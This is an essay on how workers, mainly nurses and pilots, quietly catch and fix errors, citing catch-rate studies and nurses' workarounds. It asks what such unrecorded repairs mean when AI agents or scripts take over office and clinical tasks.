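# How people quietly absorb errors at work, and what is lost when AI agents take over

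## What is error absorption, and who does it?

A nurse in an intensive care unit in Tehran noticed an error in a doctor's order and told the doctor, who agreed and corrected it. *Attempting to protect self and patient* (Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani, 2023) reports the exchange from interviews with 20 nurses at three teaching hospitals. Anyone who opened the patient's chart a week later might have found only the correct order.

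Error absorption means detecting and correcting an error before it does harm, whether or not anyone records it. A repair is a single act of error absorption by a person, such as the nurse's word with the doctor. Most workplaces depend on repairs to some degree. For example, a clerk notices that a supplier has billed the same job twice, or an engineer doubts a drawing and phones the person who drew it. Sociologists of work have written about such acts since the 1980s, usually as part of how people coordinate their tasks, while safety researchers came to them by studying accidents and near misses. Repairs now matter to anyone planning to hand office or clinical tasks to AI agents, because the person who did a step may also have caught the mistakes in it.

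Hospital safety research uses the verb "absorb" in this sense. In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) wrote that safe design should make it difficult for individuals to err and should "absorb" the errors that occur anyway, by which they meant allowing them to be detected and corrected before they cause harm. They described the system as absorbing the errors, but very often somebody in the system has to notice them, and the design can only leave that person enough time and information to do so.

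It can be hard to tell whether someone caught an error before it did harm. One of the Tehran nurses described an infusion of vancomycin, an antibiotic that has to run in slowly, which went in all at once. The patient flushed and itched all over, and the nurse stopped the infusion, told the doctor and helped to treat the reaction. This was limiting harm rather than absorbing an error, because the error had already reached the patient. Another nurse saw a patient's oxygen reading fall, found the patient turning blue, and traced the problem to a wrong oxygen setting on the ventilator. Whether this counts as absorption depends on whether a short spell of low oxygen is itself harm or only a warning of it. Reasonable people will draw that line in different places, and so will count different numbers of absorbed errors.

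Error absorption includes interception, which is catching someone else's error before it reaches the person it would harm, as the nurse did with the doctor's order. A nurse who notices her own miscalculation while drawing up a syringe has also absorbed an error, but she hasn't intercepted one. A buffer is any person, pause or check that stops an error from travelling further through a workflow. An overnight wait before a payment run can be a buffer if someone uses it to look for errors.

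### Articulation work

Sociologists came to study repairs through the more general question of how separate tasks, done by separate people, add up to a finished job. Anselm Strauss, in *Creating Sociological Awareness*, which reprints his 1985 article "Work and the Division of Labor", calls the whole set of tasks in a project its "arc of work". People plan some of the arc, but unexpected events then change the tasks and their order, so except in very standard projects nobody knows the full arc until they look back over it. Somebody has to line up the tasks with one another and people with the tasks. Strauss calls this articulation work, "a supra-type of work".

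His hospital fieldwork includes an example of it. A heart patient arrives in the recovery room after surgery and needs perhaps ten or twenty connections between body and machines. Two or three nurses and technicians make the connections they are skilled at, a physician makes others, and perhaps four more people wait their turn at the foot of the bed. Nobody has made a mistake, but the job still depends on everyone knowing when to step forward.

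Strauss treats work on errors as a separate type of work, alongside types such as clinical safety work and comfort work. He divides the correction of a safety error into discerning the error, calling for its correction, correcting it, and monitoring the correction. Each act may require a different skill and a different person. In the Tehran case, the nurse discerned the error and called for its correction, and the doctor corrected it. A process chart with a box marked "doctor amends order" would show only the doctor's correction, which is arguably the easiest of these acts.

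In "Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace" (1986), Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star extended the definition of articulation work to explicitly include recovering from errors, along with scheduling, gathering resources and reconciling conflicts. The nurse's repair is articulation work under their definition. But error absorption and articulation work only partly overlap. Booking an operating theatre is articulation work even when nothing has gone wrong, and a pharmacist assigned to check prescriptions absorbs errors without doing articulation work, because checking is already part of the plan.

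Gerson and Star's own case comes from a health insurer. Insurers attach codes to medical procedures and pay claims by code, so changing a code can change what the company pays, and to whom. Different groups made conflicting demands on the codes, and one unit had to reconcile them. The published manual listed the codes but showed none of this work, so readers couldn't see which groups had wanted something else or what the unit had traded away to reach codes that everyone could use.

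Negotiating over a codebook can be a way of absorbing errors, because a conflict over categories can produce wrong records even when nobody makes a slip. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a passage in Geoffrey Bowker and Star's book *Sorting Things Out*, imagines two clerks entering data into a large database. One considers abortion a crime and leaves it out of the medical records, while the other considers it a routine medical procedure and includes it. Each clerk is consistent, but the database isn't, and figures drawn from it will be off until somebody notices. If nobody had reconciled the conflicting demands at the insurer, the mismatches would presumably have surfaced later as wrong or disputed payments, if at all.

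This case shows that a document can be accurate and complete as a list of codes and still be a poor guide to the job that produced it. A new team that inherited only the manual would have had the results of the last round of conflicts but no way to handle new ones. One unit in one company is too little evidence to judge how common such work is.

Bowker and Star describe articulation work as work that gets things "back on track" when the unexpected happens. They name head nurses, secretaries, homeless people, parents and air traffic controllers as people who do it, and add that all of us do it to keep our own work going. Rank and job title are weak guides to who does it. Strauss cites a team of engineers building a new model of computer, where certain men turned out to be the best at finding the machine's faults in the last and most difficult stretch. They took on this role themselves after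 others had failed, without being picked by a manager, so a staff directory would not have identified them.

### Invisible work

Invisible work is work that does not appear in job descriptions, process charts or performance measures. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) write that "No work is inherently either visible or invisible." They argue that we see work through indicators such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. The indicators change with the setting, and people negotiate over which ones count.

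Repairs score badly on every indicator in that list. A phone call about a doubtful order involves no physical strain and produces no new object, and if it succeeds, the outcome is the one everybody expected anyway. But a hospital could make this work visible by asking its nurses to log each such call, and it would have a tally by the end of the week.

Star and Strauss discuss three ways that work can go unseen, which Bonnie Nardi (1998) summarises in *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue containing their article. People may treat the worker as a non-person, as employers have often treated domestic servants. They may see the worker but overlook the work, as happens to nurses whose activity fades into the background of a ward. Or a report may reduce both to formal or numerical indicators, so that a manager reading it sees neither.

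Nardi, who edited the issue with Yrjö Engeström, also sorts invisible work into four kinds:

- work in places that outsiders do not see, such as the skilled searching that reference librarians do behind the scenes;
- work that passes for routine or manual and in fact takes considerable knowledge and problem solving, such as that of telephone operators;
- work by people whom others overlook, such as domestic servants;
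- informal processes that belong to nobody's job description, among them open-ended meetings, gossip, humour and storytelling.

Repairs can turn up under any of these headings, but the telephone operators are closest to the subject. Their employers defined the job as rote and tried to script it second by second to save money, but callers did not stick to the script. One of Nardi's examples is "My heat has been turned off. Who do I call?", a question that a directory could not match to a number. Michael Muller, in *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators* (1999), studied operators at a large American telephone company and treated each call as collaborative work between operator and customer. According to Nardi, he found that operators used extensive knowledge to help people work through badly formed requests. An operator who turns a muddled question into the right one stops an error before it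 leads to a wrong number, but the company's time sheet shows only a slightly long call.

Nardi warns that reorganisations tend to cut this work, because planners chart and measure what they can see and allot no time or staff to the rest. Her example is the library at Apple Computer, which the company closed during a round of budget cuts. In September 1997, in a last effort to save it, somebody showed a senior executive around. He said to the head of the library, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Nardi blames the closure partly on the invisibility of the librarians' work. This is an anecdote from an admirer of the library, and she does not try to measure what the engineers lost. But the executive's remark illustrates how librarians can look superfluous when the engineers they help always seem to know things.

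The people who do this work may not notice it either. In *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety*, Cook, Render and Woods (2000) described "gaps", the points where care loses information or momentum or is interrupted. Staff anticipate and bridge most gaps, so gaps rarely lead to open failure. They argue that bridging is so much a part of ordinary technical work that neither insiders nor outsiders recognise it as a separate activity. If they are right, asking staff to list their repairs will reveal only some of them.

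### Checks, repairs, workarounds and tacit knowledge

People often confuse four different things when they talk about how an organisation really works. Each calls for a different response when a machine takes over the work.

A formal check is a step that the procedure itself prescribes. *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients* describes a hospital where pharmacists analysed every prescribed course of chemotherapy, and a dose more than 5% too high or too low counted as an error. Staff also double-checked the preparation of the drugs. Checks like these appear on the process chart and have someone responsible for them, so a planner who automates the process at least knows that they exist. The researchers learned of errors in giving the drugs to patients only when a nurse or doctor volunteered a report, so the hospital detected errors less reliably at that stage.

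An unrecorded repair is a correction that doesn't appear in the organisation's files, usually because no procedure required it. The Tehran nurse's query about the doctor's order was an unrecorded repair if the nurse wrote nothing down. The same person can easily do both required checks and unrecorded repairs in an afternoon. For example, a pharmacist completes the required dose check, finds nothing wrong, and then rings the ward anyway because the patient's weight looks like a typing error.

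A workaround is an informal departure from the set procedure that gets a task done when the procedure is blocked. In an example from Bowker and Star, the host of a talk forgets to order a projector, so the speaker quickly prints a handout. The talk goes ahead, but nobody has corrected the host's mistake, and the next speaker will find no projector either. Unlike a repair, a workaround may get past an error without removing it. Workarounds can also create a lot of extra work. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of getting generative AI to function in one organisation, applies Strauss's idea of articulation work to what followed from building an unofficial system. Much of the effort went into colleagues' territorial disputes and into bureaucracy, which once held up progress for months until a senior academic intervened. The author was a party to those disputes,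 so the account gives one side of them.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Nurses in the Tehran study found some of the errors through what Najafi Ghezeljeh and colleagues call nurses' intuition. The nurse sensed that something was wrong before she or he could say what it was.

Repairs missing from the records often don't depend on tacit knowledge. One nurse in the same study described making an error and then injecting furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, "without informing anyone". The nurse knew which drug to use and why, but kept the repair quiet. It may not have been a good repair; the nurse feared it might make the patient's blood pressure drop, and worried about the episode at home for a long time afterwards. Tacit knowledge can also play a part in catching errors that are recorded. A pharmacist may log a caught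 error in full, with date and dose, but be unable to explain what made that prescription look odd among two hundred others.

A person may be able to describe a repair that nobody recorded. Whether they can describe it determines how much can be learned through elicitation, which means getting people to reveal what they do and know through interviews, observation or records. If a repair is merely unrecorded, a trusted interviewer may need to do little more than ask. Tacit knowledge is harder to elicit, though patient questioning can draw out some kinds.

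### AI agents and fixed-rule automation

Office automation is decades old, and most of it follows rules written in advance. In robotic process automation, or RPA, a software robot clicks and types through the same screens a clerk would use, doing the same thing every time. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task, with little or no human direction between steps. With agents, according to *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026), predesigned rules, models or scripts no longer fully determine the route through a process.

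How independent a system must be to count as an agent is partly a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, counted a system as an agent if it could make at least three tool calls on its own, accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, choose its tools, and had write access to a computer. Such a system could still leave critical decisions to its user. Write access matters most for errors, because a system that can change records can also pass a mistake straight to whoever reads them next.

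*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places systems on a continuum, from those whose designers have fixed both what the system does and how, to those that settle more of this while they run. It also distinguishes agentic workflows, where designers fix the order of the steps and the model fills in some of them, from agentic systems, where the model decides the order. Most of the company deployments its authors observed were workflows with agentic steps. So when a firm announces that an agent has taken over a job, the model may well be working within a sequence that somebody drew up beforehand, quite possibly from a process chart. Repairs that staff used to make between the steps will be missing from that sequence unless a designer knew about them.

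Scripts and agents also respond differently to unexpected changes. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), which compares the two approaches in healthcare, notes from earlier research that RPA robots need frequent reconfiguration because web pages change their layout. Agents adapt better, though they may need more computing power and cost more to run. Adapting is usually an advantage, but when an agent gets past an unfamiliar screen by itself, nobody comes to look. A robot would have halted there, and the person who came to fix it might have noticed other things too.

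A supplier may bill the same job twice, with a new invoice number the second time. An experienced clerk may remember the job and ring the supplier. A script that looks only for repeated invoice numbers will pay both bills. An agent might compare the descriptions and dates, spot the duplicate and hold the payment, though no rule told it to. It might also pay both bills and mark the task complete. This would be a silent failure, one that looks like normal completion and so prompts no one to act. The script fails silently here too, but someone can read its rule and work out which duplicates it will miss. It is more practical to test an agent on real cases, for instance in a parallel run, where the agent and the people it may replace handle the same cases and somebody compares the results.

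Bringing in such systems also creates repair work for the people who stay. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) reviews research on the subject, including a study of two waste-handling sites by Sarah Fox and colleagues. Fox's team coined the term "patchwork" for the human effort that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does in practice. Workers at those sites constantly calibrated, troubleshot and repaired the machines to keep them useful. Patchwork makes up for the new machine's shortcomings, whereas the nurse in Tehran was catching a colleague's mistake. An organisation can easily gain a lot of patchwork while losing repairs like the nurse's.

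## How many errors do people stop?

When an organisation removes a person from a process, the loss depends partly on how many errors that person was stopping. Few organisations know this number. Hospitals come closest, because a wrong drug dose is fairly easy to define and researchers have looked for such errors day by day.

### Drug errors in two Boston hospitals

Leape and colleagues also tried to count errors in the study where they wrote of absorbing them. The study covered 11 units, five of them intensive care units, at two Boston teaching hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, between February and July 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day to ask staff about errors, and read every patient's chart daily. When they found a possible error, a colleague from the same profession interviewed each person involved. The researchers promised confidentiality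 and kept the answers out of disciplinary proceedings.

In the companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, Bates, Cullen, Laird and colleagues (1995) counted 247 drug injuries among 4,031 admissions and judged 70 of them (28%) preventable. They found another 194 cases where an error could have injured the patient but did not, either by luck or because somebody caught it. Together with the 70 preventable injuries, that makes 264 events. Leape and colleagues traced these to 334 errors, since in 55 of the events something had gone wrong at more than one stage. They left out errors that could not have hurt anybody, such as many single missed doses.

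| Stage | Errors | Caught in time | Not caught, no injury | Not caught, injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) | 26 | 41 |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 (33%) | 25 | 2 |
| Pharmacy dispenses it | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 | 4 |
| Nurse gives it to the patient | 126 | 2 (2%) | 84 | 40 |
| All stages | 334 | 91 (27%) | 156 | 87 |

Nurses made 86% of the 91 interceptions and pharmacists 12%.

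Staff catch the largest share of errors in doctors' orders and almost none of those made at the bedside. Several people handle an order before the drug reaches the patient, but when a nurse draws up the wrong dose, there is usually nobody after her to notice. The kind of mistake doesn't explain the difference, since it also appears among wrong doses alone. Staff caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered, but only 2 of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug.

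Still, the 2% partly reflects how errors were counted. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, Leape and colleagues recorded three errors, reasoning that each person could have prevented it. Some of the 126 bedside errors were therefore doctors' errors that a nurse had failed to stop, which by definition nobody caught. The companion paper places about 24 of the 70 preventable injuries at the administration stage, while Leape and colleagues count 40 injurious errors there. Earlier errors that nurses failed to stop probably account for most of the difference.

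### What the nurses' catches were worth

In the table, nurses caught 55 of the doctors' 130 ordering errors and pharmacists caught 8, which left 67. Without the nurses, 122 would have got through. By a rough calculation, the hospitals would have needed to cut ordering errors by about 45%, from 130 to about 71, to bring that number back down to 67.

In general, suppose that nurses catch a share *n* of the errors and pharmacists a share *p*. With *E* errors, *E*(1 − *n* − *p*) get past both. If the nurses' catches disappear and the number of errors changes to *E′*, then *E′*(1 − *p*) get through. Setting the two equal gives the break-even cut:

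required cut = *n* / (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is 55/130 and *p* is 8/130, so the required cut is 55/122, or 45%.

This assumes that nobody else would catch the errors that the nurses had been catching, and that pharmacists would go on catching the same 6% of ordering errors. Either assumption could be wrong. Pharmacists might well have stopped some of the 55 orders if nurses hadn't stopped them first. If others caught 11 of them, the required cut would fall to about 40%. Pharmacists who knew that nurses no longer checked might also become more careful, or they might be too busy to do any more.

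The calculation also assumes that every error is equally serious and that nurses stop catching doctors' errors altogether, which is a more drastic change than most reorganisations bring. It is best read as a measure of how much the nurses' catches protected patients. If a new ordering system had halved doctors' errors but also ended the nurses' catches, patients would have been only slightly safer than before. One of the two hospitals was introducing computerised drug ordering at the time, to prevent errors and to catch more of them.

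### Intensive care nurses

Later researchers studied intensive care nurses and got very different numbers depending on their methods. *Recovery from medical errors* (2006) combined incident reports with direct observation of nurses in a ten-bed coronary care unit at an academic hospital. Over 147 days, the researchers found 142 errors from which nurses had recovered, 69% of them before the error reached the patient. Direct observation found 61% of the errors, even though it totaled only 150 hours, or about six days.

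That is about one recovered error every hour and three quarters of observation. The Boston investigators, who relied on charts and staff accounts, found about one interception every three weeks in each unit. Much of this gap arises because the coronary care study counted errors of every kind, while the Boston study counted only potentially harmful drug errors. But the coronary care study used the same definition throughout, and a few days of observation still found more than months of reports did.

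Surveys produce yet another estimate. Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley (2010), in *Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses*, asked nurses online which of 25 kinds of error they had recovered in the past year. The 345 who answered reported recovering 18,578 errors, or about one per nurse per week, and rated nearly a quarter of them potentially lethal. These figures are high but uncertain, because the nurses were recalling a whole year and judged the lethality themselves. The researchers also recruited them by asking contacts to pass on a link, which would tend to attract people with catches to report.

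Diary studies don't rely on people's memory of a whole year. For *Frequency and Type of Errors and Near Errors*, Balas, Scott and Rogers (2006) gave logbooks to a random sample of American critical care nurses, and 502 of them kept the logs for two or four weeks. *Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors* summarises an analysis led by Ann Rogers, in which 184 of 502 critical care nurses discovered 367 errors in 28 days. That is about one error per nurse every five weeks, a fifth of the rate in the internet survey. The diaries could easily undercount errors, because a tired nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may not write everything down. *Medication-related incidents at 19 hospitals* cites earlier estimates for critical care nurses that range from one recovered error a week to two in every eight-hour shift. For a nurse who works five shifts a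 week, the highest estimate is ten times the lowest.

The logbooks also show people catching their own mistakes, which the Boston table mostly misses. Balas and colleagues asked nurses to note the errors they made and the times they caught themselves about to make one. The nurses recorded 224 errors and 350 near errors. One needed to give 64 units of regular insulin, picked up a vial of a slower-acting type, and noticed when about to draw up the dose. Another began to hang a drip in the wrong patient's room after answering a call light with the bag in hand. If the nurse puts the vial back, a chart reviewer will find nothing, so the true catch rate at the bedside in Boston was probably well above 2%.

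Nurses caught some kinds of mistake much more often than others. Among the drug errors they described, they stopped 17 of 23 that involved the wrong patient and 28 of 41 that involved the wrong drug, but only 6 of 34 omitted doses. A plausible reason is that a nurse can see a wrong vial in their hand but has no such prompt to notice a forgotten dose. These proportions suggest that people are better at catching wrong actions than missing ones, but they are uncertain because nurses gave no description for two thirds of the near errors.

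### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

A much-quoted figure in aviation is 20%. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), states that 20% of flights have malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) also gives 20%, but describes the malfunctions only as a threat to managing the flight path.

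Both took the figure from the 2013 *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, written by a working group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers. For normal operations, the group used data from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride along on ordinary flights and note what the crew has to deal with. The audits covered 9,155 flights worldwide, so 20% means about 1,800 flights on which an observer noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat, defined as something that "can increase operational complexity and potentially decrease safety margins". Some of these malfunctions will have needed prompt action from the crew, but others perhaps little more than a checklist and some extra attention, so the NASA wording is a little stronger than its source.

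The 20% also measures something different from the hospital figures. The audits counted how often crews faced an equipment malfunction, not how often they prevented harm. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at about 2 in 10 million passenger jet flights, so ten million flights would include around two million with a malfunction and about two with a fatal accident. Pilots don't account for the whole difference, because designers build in spare systems and write procedures for most of the failures they foresee.

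The crew's part is easier to see, however, when a failure has no procedure. In January 2008 both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height on the final approach to Heathrow. The British investigators called this unprecedented, and noted that the crew kept the aircraft under control so that it struck the ground with its wings level. The working group lists this among the cases where pilots reduced a risk by drawing on their own knowledge and skill, but accident statistics count it only as an accident.

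Malfunctions featured in over half of the 20 major incidents that the working group reviewed but in only four of its 26 accidents (15%). This would fit with crews usually keeping a malfunction from becoming an accident, and the group describes the incidents as cases of successful handling. But four accidents is a small number, and the group picked its cases for their bearing on flight path management. It warned that they do not show how often such things happen in general. The audits are better evidence, because the observers were on board whether or not anything went wrong. The observers also found that only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight computer.

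### Why the true rate is hard to know

Both numbers in a catch rate, the errors caught and the total errors, are uncertain. Leape and colleagues thought that the real interception rate "may well be considerably higher" than their 27%. In their example, a doctor gives a wrong order by telephone. If the nurse questions it and the doctor changes it before the nurse writes anything down, the chart contains only the correct order. A hundred more catches of this kind would have raised the rate from 27% to 44%.

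Counting the errors that nobody noticed would instead lower the rate. A patient may receive the wrong dose, come to no harm and go home without the staff or the investigators finding out. The researchers accepted that they had undoubtedly missed some errors. Three hundred unnoticed errors would have lowered the rate to 14%. The published counts don't show which correction should be larger.

Unrecorded catches raise the break-even point. Suppose that nurses had caught another 55 ordering errors without leaving any record. The number reaching patients would still have been 67, but ordering errors would have to fall by 62%, instead of 45%, to make up for the loss of the nurses. A manager who counts only recorded catches will therefore set the target for a replacement too low.

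The way researchers collect reports can also affect who gets credit for catching errors. In Boston, the investigators were nurses who visited the wards every day. Pharmacists also reported catches, but a pharmacist who resolved a prescription error in the central pharmacy may have had fewer chances to mention it, so the 86% credited to nurses could be somewhat too high.

Accident records are worse still, because a flight or a prescription enters them only after people have failed to stop an error. Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a problem the statistician Abraham Wald faced in the Second World War. The military wanted to put armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in other places had not come back, so those were the places to protect. Accident investigators have the opposite problem, because they see mostly the losses. The NASA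 team interviewed pilots and controllers partly to fill this gap. Six years earlier, the working group had found very few data sources that record pilots or controllers overcoming a difficult situation.

People also cause a large share of the errors, which limits this argument. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge analyses that implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and the working group found errors in handling the aircraft manually in over 60% of the accidents it reviewed. In Boston, nurses intercepted about 78 errors, but 126 errors occurred at the administration stage, when nurses give the drugs. These counts don't show that the nurses did more harm than good, because somebody has to give the drugs and some of the 126 were other people's errors that the nurses failed to stop. But a fair estimate of what a person contributes must include the errors that would disappear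 if that person were removed.

Secretaries and nurses copied doctors' handwritten orders by hand. At that stage 40 errors arose, and nobody caught 27 of them. A system that sent the doctor's order straight to the pharmacy would eliminate these errors by removing the copying. But checking the copy also gave a nurse a reason to read the order. If some of the 55 catches happened then, removing the step would have meant losing some of those catches. The published figures don't show when the nurses noticed the doctors' errors.

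### Carrying the figures to other work

The percentages give limited guidance about other workplaces because they come from two large urban teaching hospitals in 1993, where doctors wrote most orders by hand. Leape and colleagues expected the same kinds of problem in most hospitals but not necessarily the same rates. They estimated that patients on the study units received about 700,000 doses, which means about five serious errors per 10,000 doses. A workplace with more frequent or more obvious errors could have a very different catch rate.

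The pattern across the stages is better supported. The much later study of incident reports from 19 hospitals also found that most reported prescribing errors were stopped before they reached the patient, while most reported administration errors were not. Incident reports have many gaps, but they are a different method and show the same pattern. It seems reasonable to expect something similar in an office or a drawing room, where an error made early, with knowledgeable people still to handle the work, would have a better chance of being caught than one made at the last step.

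How much those people know probably matters as much as how many there are. In *Strategies used by critical care nurses*, nurses in focus groups said they identified errors partly by knowing the patient, the "players" and the plan of care. A payments clerk who has dealt with the same suppliers for years has a similar advantage over someone who approves two hundred invoices an hour from a list of totals, even though each counts as one reviewer on the process chart.

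The break-even formula applies wherever somebody has counted the catches, but the required cut in errors has to come where the errors begin. In the hospitals, they began with the doctor's order, which better information could improve. In an accounts office, many errors arrive from outside. If a clerk catches suppliers' duplicate invoices, whatever replaces the clerk can't reduce the number of duplicates sent by doing its own work more accurately. Either it or somebody further along has to catch them.

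## Why do the fixes go unrecorded, and do they always help?

When people fix a problem at work, they usually carry on with the job and don't tell anyone who could stop it from happening again. Tucker and Edmondson documented this habit in *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures* (2003). They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours, then interviewed twelve nurses. They chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the habit.

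The researchers recorded 194 process failures. Of these, 166 (86%) were what they call problems, where a nurse couldn't do a task as planned because something was missing or in the way. Typical examples were a medicine that hadn't arrived, broken equipment or an ordinary food tray delivered to a diabetic patient. The other 28 were errors, meaning tasks that somebody did wrongly or didn't need to do. Only about five of the 28 were other people's mistakes, such as a diet the previous shift's nurse had entered wrongly in the computer.

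So the study is mainly about nurses working around obstacles such as missing supplies, and has little on people intercepting errors, as happened in Tehran. It is still useful here because Tucker and Edmondson point out that problems carry less stigma than errors. If nurses don't report missing bed linen, they may well be even less likely to report a colleague's mistake.

### Fixing the case or fixing the cause

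Tucker and Edmondson call it first-order problem solving when a worker gets what they need to finish a blocked task and does nothing about the cause. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was responsible for the supply didn't learn that her unit had run out.

In second-order problem solving, the worker also acts on the cause of the problem. A new nurse from intensive care moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him there in his specialised bed, although the ward's nurse protested that the bed had to go back. When intensive care phoned for it, the ward's nurse returned it and also rang the manager there to explain what had happened, so that somebody could correct the new nurse.

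Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses responded to 93% of problems without drawing attention to them. The remaining 7% is a generous count, because it includes any response that drew attention to the problem, even if nothing came of it. When nurses needed help, they mostly asked people they were close to, who often weren't the best placed to correct the fault.

Nurses spend an estimated 42 minutes of each eight-hour shift on these small fixes, or about 9% of their time, according to earlier work by Tucker that Tucker and Spear (2006) cite in *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing*. Tucker and Edmondson's figure is 33 minutes, for failures that the hospital could have removed. Tucker and Spear also followed 11 nurses through their shifts at six hospitals and counted 8.4 failures per eight hours. At that rate, 42 minutes comes to about five minutes per failure.

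When a fix takes only five minutes, it is reasonable for a nurse not to report the problem, but the lost time adds up for the ward. If linen runs out once on every shift, three shifts a day, nurses would spend about 91 hours a year fetching more. If one nurse spent an hour getting the laundry to change its deliveries, the ward would recover that time in four days. But she would work only a few of the shifts that benefit, and her patients would have to wait while she was on the phone.

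### Why people keep quiet

Many nurses don't have time to report problems. The nurses Tucker and Spear followed spent an average of 3.1 minutes on a task, switched patients every 11 minutes, and stayed 45 minutes after their shifts without pay. Someone this busy is unlikely to fill in a form about a problem she has already solved.

Pride also plays a part. Seven of nine nurses told Tucker and Edmondson that they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. The nurse who fetched the linen said, "Working around problems is just part of my job," and added that she brought back several sets for her colleagues. Pilots and controllers interviewed by NASA also saw adapting as just part of the job. People who see a fix as part of the job have no particular reason to mention it.

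Others keep quiet because they don't want to look like complainers. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed that their manager expected them to get through the daily disruptions on their own, though this is only a rough guide because there were about a dozen of them. One imagined her manager replying, "Solve it yourself." Even the nurse who rang about the bed first said that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble. Tucker and Edmondson argue that hospitals have the wrong idea of a good employee, and would learn more from a "noisy complainer" who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply department. But people may stop speaking up if nothing changes. A nurse said of colleagues who used to make suggestions, "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

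A fix that breaks a rule is riskier to admit. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied how nurses in two Australian hospitals used electronic medication records, over 91 shifts. Nurses lowered their voices when they talked about workarounds and called them "dodgy" or "naughty". One nurse, whom the researchers had seen using workarounds, denied ever using them in a private interview, but then agreed in a group discussion with senior staff that they were a normal part of the work. Because answers can change with the setting, asking a person once may not reveal their workarounds.

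Some of these workarounds also left false records. Nurses sometimes gave a medicine early and signed for it at the scheduled time, so that they appeared to have followed the procedure. They told colleagues informally, to prevent anyone from giving a second dose. Anyone who later reconstructed the work from the computer would find a complete record with the wrong times and no sign of these conversations.

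Staff may also leave fixes unrecorded for legal reasons. When a prescription had expired and no doctor was available to renew it, nurses had to choose between withholding a medicine the patient needed and giving it without a valid order. They could not comfortably write down either choice. Managers may also prefer not to know. Casual nurses at one hospital were not supposed to hold the keys on a ward, but managers put them in charge when it suited the organisation. One nurse said that if there were an incident, "I am hung out to dry". A written record here would show that the hospital relied on staff to break its own policy.

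The insurance unit that Gerson and Star studied even had a policy of not documenting its decisions. In hospitals, the evidence for this kind of motive comes mostly from what nurses believed would happen to them, so it's weaker than the evidence on time pressure, which researchers could measure with a watch. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, also includes a study of nurses who avoided having to report errors by changing what counted as an error.

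Still, people will often record problems if asked. In *Operational failures detected by frontline acute care nurses*, nurses who agreed to log failures during ten shifts reported 27,298 over 4,497 shifts, or about six per shift. Managers may also know roughly how many failures occur. In Tucker and Spear's survey, managers estimated that their nurses met 5.7 failures per shift, while the nurses reported 4.5. But to remove the cause of a failure, a manager needs details that the total doesn't provide, such as which medicine was missing last night and why.

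### When the fix is the danger

When a nurse is about to give a wrong dose, there is almost no one left to catch it, as the Boston figures showed. Many hospitals therefore use barcodes. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packet, and a computer gives a warning if either doesn't match the doctor's order. This protects the patient only if the nurse scans the right things at the right time.

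Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff used these systems at five American hospitals. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings, and analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, nurses left out a step, and in another they recorded a medicine as given before giving it. The other seven involved unauthorised steps, such as sticking spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs and carts, or carrying them on belts. When a nurse scans one of these copies, the computer gives its confirmation without any check on who is in the bed.

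The researchers identified 31 probable causes, many of them ordinary. Patients chewed their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts didn't fit into the rooms. On some packets, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medicines they charted. An override was any dose recorded without a confirming scan, so the figure covers more than dismissed warnings about the wrong drug. For 24,620 of the 31,772 overrides, the logged reason was that something would not scan. Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or harm, and concluded that workarounds "may be beneficial, neutral, or dangerous". An urgent medicine may do more good if the nurse gives it straight away than if she first looks for a working scanner.

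The scans did catch mistakes, though. In one year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient, nearly four for every thousand scans. If unscanned doses were wrong equally often, the computer would have missed about 120 mismatches a month. Nurses might have noticed some of them by eye, and some might have been harmless, so this is only a rough indication of the harm the overrides did.

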